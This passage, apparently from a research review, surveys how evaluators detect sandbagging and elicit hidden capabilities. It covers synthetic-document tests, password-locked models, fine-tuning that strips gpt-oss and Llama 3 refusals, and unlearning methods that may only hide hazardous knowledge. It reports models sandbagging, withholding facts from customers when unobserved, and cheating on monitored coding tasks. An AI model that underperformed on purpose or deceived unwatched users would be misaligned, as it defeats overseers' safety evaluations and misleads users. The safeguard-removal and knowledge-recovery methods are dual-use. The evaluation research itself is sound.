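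The invented documents that convinced Kimi K2.6 a threat was real are part of a detection method that Haroen and colleagues published in October 2026. The method measures whether a model changes its behaviour when it believes a high score will have bad consequences, so it tests whether the model has a motive to underperform, not whether it is hiding an ability.

The tester begins with a short description of an invented world in which the threat is real. Another AI model turns this into a large collection of documents, written as if the facts were true, and the tester fine-tunes the suspect model on them. The tester gives the model ordinary questions with and without a note that mentions the threat, both before and after the fine-tuning, and calculates

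gap = failure rate with the note − failure rate without the note

For Kimi, which had instructions to sandbag, the gap between the two failure rates grew by 53 points. The test uses the gap because the fine-tuning might make a model worse at everything, which would raise both rates but leave the gap roughly unchanged.

Fine-tuning might also create the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. To check, the team used a version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to seek rewards. The model played a sales assistant that could withhold unwelcome facts from a customer. When the prompt suggested that nobody was watching, the documents increased how often it withheld them from 9% to 33%. The same procedure had no such effect on the ordinary model, and documents on an unrelated subject did not significantly increase withholding in the reward-seeking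 one. These controls are good evidence that the method can expose an existing tendency, although they tested dishonesty, not sandbagging.

In a set of programming tasks, Kimi cheated in 3% of monitored attempts before the fine-tuning and 32% afterwards, even though the documents were supposed to affect only unmonitored work. The team also dropped one task because the gap had shrunk. Some documents damaged the models' reasoning, so the team had to add a training step to limit this.

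The method can miss a real tendency if the model doesn't believe the documents or if the scenario gives it too little reason to underperform. The team also revised each invented world about three times after reading the models' reasoning, which would be difficult with a model that writes down little of its reasoning.

Like the blue team's most successful technique, the method requires permission to fine-tune the model. A clear positive result would show that the low scores cannot be trusted, but it would not reveal what the model can do, because a sandbagger will score lower than before once it believes the documents.

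## Prompting and fine-tuning to find what a model can do

To find out what a model can do, a tester has to keep trying to raise its score until nothing more works. If the score rises sharply, the earlier score understated what the model could do with more help. If it stays low after serious effort, the model probably lacks the capability.

### Missing capabilities and failed attempts

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. One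 successful prompt proves that the model possesses the capability, but nobody can prove that it doesn't, because that would mean trying every reasonable prompt.

Testers therefore look at why a model failed. In its guidelines, METR (2024) tells them to read every test run that scored below the maximum and sort the failures. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works for almost any task. Examples include a software bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an answer the model submits without checking despite having plenty of budget left. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A third category covers failures whose easy fix for one task would cause trouble on others.

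Testers practise on one set of tasks, fix what they can, and then run the model on a separate set. On the second set, they must either fix each spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. OpenAI applied a similar rule when it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct on its biological threat test.

Deciding which failures are spurious requires judgement. METR suggests that a behavioural failure is spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. The guidelines also warn that a model that fails even easy tasks has probably had poor elicitation. If the overall score drops after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. This sign is especially useful on a lower-is-safer benchmark, where a developer gains by discarding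 successful runs. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under these guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### The ladder of elicitation

Elicitation methods form a rough ladder, from a plain prompt to further training. Each one tests a different explanation for a low score.

| Method | Explanation it tests | What could still keep the score low |
|---|---|---|
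| Plain prompt | None; only a high score is informative | Any of the causes below |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The model misunderstood the task or the answer format | Training that makes the model ignore the examples |
| Repeated sampling | The model was unlucky on one attempt | An error or refusal that recurs every time |
| Tools, such as a browser or command line | The model lacked information or a way to check its work | Refusal, or poor use of the tools |
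| Removal of refusals | The model was unwilling to answer | Wrong answers that it gives without refusing |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | The model had a habit of answering badly | Demonstrations that are wrong or too hard to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning | The model succeeds too rarely to score well | An ability that never appears in its attempts |

Methods that involve no further training can greatly improve a model's performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The institute's list of methods includes prompts, tools and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

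A tester who samples a model repeatedly can score the answers in two ways. One is to count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, which suits tasks where an attacker could recognise success. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported results of this kind, with five attempts, in its weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other is to take the most common answer, which corrects occasional slips but can't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

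Which of the methods in the table a tester needs to use depends on who might misuse the model. An ordinary user of a closed model can prompt it but usually can't retrain it without the developer's permission. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use every method. METR recommends some fine-tuning even for closed models, because someone might steal the weights and because a tester can't anticipate every clever prompt that millions of users will try. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails only the particular tasks in a test.

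### Recovery from password-locked models

On a password-locked model, a natural measure of how well a method works is

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, they needed a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice demonstration is a single letter, which teaches the model much less about how to behave than a full solution does. WMDP has the same format, so a tester should expect to need hundreds of demonstrations for it too.

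Worked examples in the prompt were less reliable. The team trained the MMLU model to answer badly even when its prompt contained a correctly answered question. A tester who had stopped at worked examples would have underestimated the model.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous capabilities. If the newer model could do things that the earlier one couldn't, this training may not have revealed them.

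Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others. Training a model on one branch of mathematics restored its performance in the other branches, and a model locked on both mathematics and programming improved on both after training on either. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. In the auditing game described above, however, examples of other tasks did not improve Oak's performance on the hacking test.

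Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the team had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in programs, provided that the locked model sometimes gave good answers at the start. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model, and failed completely on a model that had learned to produce random text.

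The model's initial accuracy matters. A model that is right 5% of the time will produce about 32 correct answers in 640 attempts, enough to fill half of the first training set. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing none, in which case the first round would reinforce only wrong answers.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on password-locked models: worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. Both studies therefore support fine-tuning a model before concluding that it lacks a capability.

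Hidden abilities may be harder to recover when underperformance arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform the tasks as well as possible before locking them, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. They also trained very small models that were locked from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still not many.

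### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this approach on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked what a skilled attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, do. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing time and collect specialist training data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

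The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. The team then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology training included a web browser, and the hacking training included a command line and 264 practice challenges.

Scores in biology rose substantially after fine-tuning. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it always refused. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

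The model improved only slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, and the gain could have been due to chance. In simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser also helped very little. The model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found useful information in only 4%. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points.

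Repeated sampling would have raised the hacking score, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve of their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for vulnerabilities might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

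These results show how elicitation can separate the possible causes of a low score. The 0% on the biology questions came from refusals, and the score rose once the team trained those away. The hacking scores stayed low under several different methods, which makes a real lack of ability much more likely. It doesn't prove one, because the model often gave up too soon or mishandled its tools, and some failures of this kind count as spurious under METR's guidelines. But reinforcement learning on similar challenges should have corrected any habit that was easy to correct.

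The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where the biology version scored one point higher. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, even after fine-tuning.

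OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in low scores, and its own staff did the fine-tuning. Still, it used its best internal methods and published gains that made the model look more dangerous. It also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier relative to them. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better, including more varied training data, more elaborate tools, and further training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

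### Llama 3 with and without its safeguards

FAR.AI measured the effect of safeguards in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). The researchers removed the safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. They could not use the second method on the largest model.

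They measured knowledge with WMDP's biology questions and willingness with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. They then combined the two:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, complying fairly often even with its safeguards.

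At 95% compliance, the smallest model would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With the safeguards intact, most of the models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. Testing only the released versions would therefore have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest.

The formula does not correct for guessing, so a model that always complied but answered at random would score 0.25. With a correction, the accuracies of 55% and 85% fall to 40% and 80%, the shares of questions the models can answer without guessing, and the results at 95% compliance become 0.38 and 0.76. The largest model then looks twice as dangerous as the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as dangerous.

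Refusals did not affect the WMDP scores, because the software followed the standard procedure of always picking an answer letter. That procedure would not detect a model that had learned to rank wrong letters highest.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on harmless trivia questions, generally by 10 to 30 points compared with the original models, while the models with edited weights did about as well as before. A tester who uses only one method may therefore lower the score while trying to raise it. METR advises running several versions of a model and using the one that performs best.

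Dombrowski and colleagues caution that multiplying the two rates gives only a rough estimate. WMDP's questions are milder than the requests in the compliance test, and a model may know less about the more dangerous ones. The models also had fairly ordinary safeguards, so the results may not apply to models designed to resist fine-tuning.

### Whether training taught the ability or revealed it

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have already had the ability or learned it during the fine-tuning. Researchers know which happened if they trained the model to hide the ability themselves, but otherwise they have to infer it.

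A large gain from a small amount of training suggests that the model already had much of the ability being tested. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 16 worked answers and its score on 300 different questions rises by 40 percentage points, or 120 questions. If each worked answer contained enough information to answer three of the test questions, the training could account for only 48 of the 120, so most of the gain must have come from something the model already had. This argument no longer works after thousands of examples. OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss, for example, included WMDP's own biology and chemistry questions, so a higher WMDP score afterwards would have shown very little about what the model knew before.

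If it takes hundreds of biology questions to stop a model from underperforming, those questions may also teach it some biology. This is a particular problem for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge. A tester could instead train the model on questions about history or law, which can teach it to try its best without teaching it virology, and then test it on biology. The results on MMLU suggest that this approach can work, but a model that still scores low might be underperforming only on biology.

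Another check is to give the same training to a similar model that nobody suspects of underperforming on purpose. If the suspected model gains 35 points and the comparison model gains 8, new learning probably explains about 8 of the 35. The less alike the two models are, the less reliable this estimate is, and honest models in the auditing game gained different amounts from the same kind of training.

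Recovery of more than 100%, like Oak's on the hacking test, suggests that training did more than remove a lock. Some of Oak's extra gain may have been new skill.

A large gain from prompting or fine-tuning doesn't prove that anyone concealed the ability, even if the model already had it. The gpt-oss model gained in biology partly because it stopped refusing, and OpenAI had openly trained it to refuse. A large gain can also occur because the earlier test used a weak prompt or a misunderstood format.

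The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching it matters less when deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model benefits either way. The decision then depends on how much the training costs and whether the attacker could get the same result from a model that is already public.

### When the score stays low

A failed attempt at elicitation lowers the probability that a model has a capability, by an amount that depends on how good the method is. Suppose that a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has it. If the method would bring out a real capability with probability *r*, and never finds one that isn't there, the probability after a failed attempt is

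0.5(1 − *r*) / (0.5(1 − *r*) + 0.5) = (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

| Chance that the method brings out a real capability | Probability of the capability after a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Estimating *r* is the hard part. Tests on password-locked models suggest that *r* is high for supervised fine-tuning with good demonstrations, but nobody knows whether this holds for models that hide an ability in other ways. For tasks beyond what any available person or model can demonstrate, *r* may be much lower. Researchers have also built models that resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. Trying several methods helps most when they could fail for different reasons.

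### Published standards for elicitation

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve. They must also budget for engineers to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score.

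The Code says at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. That may be enough to try different prompts, but it leaves little time to collect demonstrations, fine-tune a model and investigate its failures.

Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, testers should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the training data, and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Reports of failed methods help an outsider judge how hard a tester tried before accepting a low score.

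Some accepted assessments still reward a low score directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the leading AI companies that belong to this industry body. One is to compare a new model with a model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can conclude that its risk is also acceptable. Under the EU's Code, a similar comparison determines which models are exempt from outside evaluation.

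Such a comparison is sound only if the developer tries equally hard to bring out what both models can do. Suppose the older model scored 60% after fine-tuning and the new one scores 55% with a plain prompt. The new model would look safer even if fine-tuning could raise its score to 75%. The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting models consistently and separating refusals from lack of ability. The Code goes further by applying its elicitation requirements to these benchmarks too.

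## How unlearning lowers a hazardous-knowledge score

Unlike elicitation, which is meant to raise a low score, unlearning is meant to produce one. An unlearning method may do this by erasing hazardous knowledge or only by hiding it.

### Why WMDP came with an unlearning method

Li and colleagues wanted researchers to aim for low WMDP scores. Developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities were mostly private and covered a few specific scenarios, so outside researchers had no shared way to measure progress in reducing those capabilities. The team also noted that jailbreaks can get past refusal training and that fine-tuning can undo the filtering of training data. A model that had really lost the hazardous knowledge could not reveal it even if jailbroken.

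The proposal was mainly for closed models. A developer would apply unlearning just before offering a model to the public, and could keep the original version for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. The public version's low score would not measure the hazardous knowledge in the original.

### From CUT to RMU

The first release of the paper introduced CUT, a method that pushed a model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger. The team therefore replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a simpler method that uses a random direction and works just as well. This suggests that both methods disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text rather than turn an expert into a novice.

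RMU uses two collections of text, one of which, the forget set, represents the knowledge to remove. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers from PubMed, including those the question writers used. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for passages on topics such as evading detection, had a language model rate each from 0 to 10 for detail about offensive hacking, and kept those rated 9 or higher. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, but the biology forget set is so closely tied to them that the test may overstate how well the unlearning extends to other hazardous material.

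The retain set represents the knowledge the model should keep. The team had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Harmless texts on the same subjects risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget.

Let *h*(*t*) be the original model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads token *t*, and *h*′(*t*) the activations of the model in training. Let *u* be a random direction of length 1, which stays fixed throughout, and *c* a number that sets the size of the target. In the May 2024 version of the paper, the two parts of the training loss are

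forget loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *cu*‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖² over the retain set

and training minimises

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

A layer with only two activations shows what the forget loss does. If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 6.5, the target is (3.9, 5.2). Suppose one hazardous word produces the activations (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Their squared distances from the target are about 35.5 and 32.9, and training pulls both towards it. If both reach the target, the later layers receive the same activations for the two words and can't distinguish them.

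The weight *α* multiplies the retain loss to protect the model's handling of ordinary text. The team set *α* to 1,200 for the small model Zephyr-7B. At that weight, if training lowers the forget loss by 30, the total loss falls only if the retain loss rises by less than 30/1,200, or 0.025.

RMU changes weights in only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it, so all the later layers keep their original weights. Neither part of the loss measures whether those later layers still store hazardous facts.

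### What happened to the scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they were less sure the benefit there would justify the damage to general ability. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after RMU. Random guessing scores 25% on all of these tests.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
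| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

After unlearning, Yi-34B's biology accuracy, corrected for guessing, fell from about 67% to about 8%. Its overall MMLU score fell by only 2 points. The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did far worse. One of them, LLMU, lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.4 points and its biology score by just 4.2.

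The overall MMLU score barely reflects the damage shown in the last two rows of the table. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, Zephyr's losses of 26.5 points in virology and 20 in computer security would lower the overall score by only 0.8 points. The virology questions are introductory, so RMU also suppressed knowledge that the team had wanted to preserve. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up much better.

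### The team's own robustness checks

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training probes on the unlearned models' activations, using half of the WMDP questions, and testing the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The team took this as evidence that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

A probe's failure to find a fact doesn't show that RMU removed it from the model. The probe reads only activations, and the model's knowledge is stored in its weights. If RMU scrambles the activations early on, the later layers may never retrieve the fact, and a probe will find no sign of it even though the weights that store it are intact.

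The team also tried an automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer a harmful request. They tested only two prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. The original Yi-34B complied within 50 steps of the search, whereas the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. A model that had never learned the subject would probably have given a fluent answer that was vague or wrong, rather than gibberish.

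Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. An appendix reports that fine-tuning restored cybersecurity performance. They consider this outside the scope of their proposal, in which the developer keeps control of the weights.

### A near-chance score with unchanged weights

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, shows directly that a model can score close to chance while keeping all the knowledge in its weights. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the model is answering.

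The developer sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and records the model's average activations for each cluster. When a question arrives, a separate small model compares it with the clusters. If the question resembles none of them, the main model answers as usual. If it resembles one or more, the software combines the recorded activations for those clusters and removes the part they share with the retain set. It then turns the model's activations away from the resulting direction without changing their overall size.

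On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model appears to know the answer to fell from about 24% to 2%. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU, which does change the weights, did slightly worse on both tests, leaving accuracy higher on WMDP (28.20%) and lower on MMLU (57.50%).

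Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the model, and that deleting the store of recorded activations restores the original. They recommend the method only for models whose weights the developer keeps private. By their account, the same weights score 43% without the outside software running and 26% with it, so the lower score can't be evidence that the weights lack the knowledge.

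More demanding tests of a model's answers can fail in the same way. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, the team compared a model that had unlearned a set of facts with one that had never seen them. On the smaller of two sets, a statistical test could not distinguish the two models' responses to questions about the forgotten facts. The test could distinguish them on the larger set, but no competing method passed the test on that set without damaging the model.

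The result means that RMU's WMDP scores can't show whether RMU erases knowledge or leaves it in place. It doesn't prove that the knowledge remains, because a method that edits weights might erase some of it.

Unlearning can also make a model refuse hazardous requests while barely changing its WMDP score. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the facts. Someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use the model to pick the right one. In Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell substantially, but the MMLU score fell too.

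### How researchers still report success

More than two years after WMDP appeared, papers on new unlearning methods still treat a score near 25% as the goal. *SAUL* (2026) tunes every method it compares until average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity is close to chance, with differences of less than half a percentage point. It calls this comparable forgetting at the benchmark level, then compares the methods' MMLU scores.

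This is a fair way to measure side effects, but it gives hiding knowledge the same credit as erasing it. It can also penalize a method designed to remove knowledge more thoroughly. Three of the methods scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, while one designed to resist relearning scored 41.4%. The comparison reflects that method's lower MMLU score but not any protection the method may offer.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also gives about 25% as the expected WMDP score for an ideal unlearned model, but it calls low accuracy alone "insufficient evidence of selective forgetting", because two of the methods it tested reached that level while substantially lowering MMLU scores. Requiring a good MMLU score excludes broken models, but a working model can still meet both requirements while keeping the hazardous knowledge, as Turani and colleagues' method shows.

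Some researchers reward scores even lower than chance. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a companion task from the WMDP paper, unlearning harmless MMLU subjects. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 38.8% to 14.6% in physics, from 56.7% to 15.3% in law and from 60.2% to 14.2% in economics. They count these as the strongest results among the eight methods they compared, four of which scored below 21% in all three subjects.

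For a score of 14.2%, the correction for guessing gives

*k* = (0.142 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.144

A figure of minus 14% can't be the share of answers a model knows. As with other scores well below chance, either the model can still recognise right answers and avoids them, or the software allows invalid answers and marks them wrong. Neither explanation implies more forgetting than a chance score of 25% does.

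Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may store the same knowledge outside the parts their method edits. But their results table, like the original WMDP table, marks a lower score as better and sets no floor at 25%.

### The TRIAGE evaluation

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) look at what unlearning changed inside the model. They divide text into three groups: the forget set, related text the model should still understand, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. The related group matters because comparing only hazardous and ordinary text can miss damage to neighbouring subjects, as the overall MMLU score did for RMU.

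For each group, they estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. If *L* is the model's error in predicting a text and *θ*ᵢ is one weight, the sensitivity is

*F*ᵢ = average of (∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ)²

They compute this before and after unlearning and express the change as a percentage:

shift = 100% × ‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖

If a model had two weights with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning lowered the second to 2, the shift would be 1/5, or 20%.

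They then assign each unlearned model to the first class in the table below whose rule it meets. The last column shows how they classified 12 methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP.

| Class | Rule | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% | ATU, Obliviate, RSV |
| Globally destructive | The shift on ordinary text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | GA, GD, SPUL, LoKU+FILA |
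| Partially localised | The shift is larger on hazardous text than on related text | RMU |
| Collateral dominant | The shift is at least as large on related text as on hazardous text | Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO |

Three methods did almost nothing, four broke the model, four also affected neighbouring subjects, and only one changed the hazardous subject more than any other. The threshold of 0.75 is somewhat arbitrary. Ataee and Triantafillou chose it because no result fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that gap would give the same classes.

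The next table compares the shifts for five methods with the relative fall in WMDP accuracy. A fall of 50% means accuracy halved.

| Method | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on related text | Shift on ordinary text | Fall in WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% |
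| GA | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% |

The four destructive methods lowered WMDP accuracy by 55% to 59%, more than any other method did. A ranking based on WMDP alone would therefore put these four broken models at the top.

RMU only narrowly falls in the better class. Its 6.04% shift for related text has an uncertainty of ±1.19 points, which is enough to close the gap with hazardous text. RMU's class also varies by model. It was partially localised on the Llama models, had no effect on Qwen3-32B and was collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B, one of the models on which Li and colleagues first demonstrated it. A method's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

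A model's multiple-choice score can change little even when its ability to predict text collapses. DPO lowered WMDP accuracy by less than a tenth, but it raised perplexity on hazardous text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by a factor of about 10³¹. The model was now useless at predicting such text, yet it could still choose the right letter for most of the questions it had answered correctly before.

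The internal measure and the accuracy scores often give conflicting results on side effects. All four collateral-dominant methods look selective when judged by accuracy, because accuracy fell more on WMDP than on related MMLU subjects. Across the 12 methods, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity had almost no correlation (−0.13). When the two conflict, Ataee and Triantafillou can't tell whether the internal change is harmless or the MMLU questions miss real damage.

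TRIAGE doesn't show whether a model has lost its knowledge either. A large shift could mean that unlearning removed a fact, suppressed it or changed how the model expresses it. Fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy in several models with large shifts. The classes are more useful for rejecting bad results, because a no-op can't have removed much of what the model knew about weapons, and a destructive result reaches chance by breaking the model.

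### Unlearning as accidental sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer might accidentally cause a model to sandbag, or hide its abilities, by using "shallow unlearning techniques in a failed attempt to remove dangerous capabilities". They did not test this risk in their auditing game.

A model that has undergone shallow unlearning closely resembles a password-locked model. It performs badly when a question resembles the forget set, much as a locked model does when the password is missing. In both cases the model still has the ability, and some feature of the input determines whether the model shows it. In Turani and colleagues' method, the comparison with the stored clusters is an explicit switch, though an imperfect one. On TOFU, it recognised 86% of the forgotten questions as originally worded and 74% after the team wrapped them in common jailbreak prompts.

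If sandbagging means strategic underperformance, the accidental case doesn't fully qualify, because neither the developer nor the model chose to hide anything. Taylor and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model sandbags if it conceals its true capabilities. The difference matters when judging a developer's honesty, but not when estimating how dangerous the model is. Accidental underperformance may even be harder to expose than the deliberate kind, because the developer has no secret for an employee to reveal and the model may have no plan to underperform that a monitor could find in its chain of thought.

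Training a model not to refuse can cause a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may remove only explicit refusals and lead to hidden underperformance instead, where the model stops declining hazardous questions and starts answering them badly. This is a particular risk for the "helpful-only" versions that developers use in dangerous-capability tests, since a tester who sees no refusals may conclude that the model is doing its best.

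## Attempts to recover unlearned knowledge

If an unlearning method has only hidden a model's knowledge, researchers should be able to recover it. They have tried using prompts and relearning tests, in which they fine-tune an unlearned model on a little data and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Success is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, as long as the test didn't teach it to the model. Failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another attempt might have recovered it.

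### The first doubts

One early unlearning method, from 2023, aimed to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Other researchers soon recovered some of the information, in one case just by changing the format of the questions (recounted in Deeb and Roger, 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*). RMU, the method published with WMDP, resisted many automated jailbreaks, but people who wrote jailbreaks by hand still got hazardous information from RMU models.

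Those jailbreaks also confirm that Li and colleagues' probes, which had detected almost none of the knowledge in RMU models, could miss knowledge the models still had.

Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked RMU more systematically. They found that jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective could work if an attacker adapted them, and that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the ability must have survived the unlearning.

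*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) compares prompt attacks with attacks that tamper with a model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The success of tampering attacks also gave a conservative estimate of the success of unseen prompt attacks. These results support METR's advice to fine-tune even closed models when testing them.

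### Training on some facts and testing on others

If an unlearned model regains its old score after 100 steps of training on virology papers, an ordinary relearning test doesn't show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger note that nobody has a reliable baseline for how many steps would distinguish the two.

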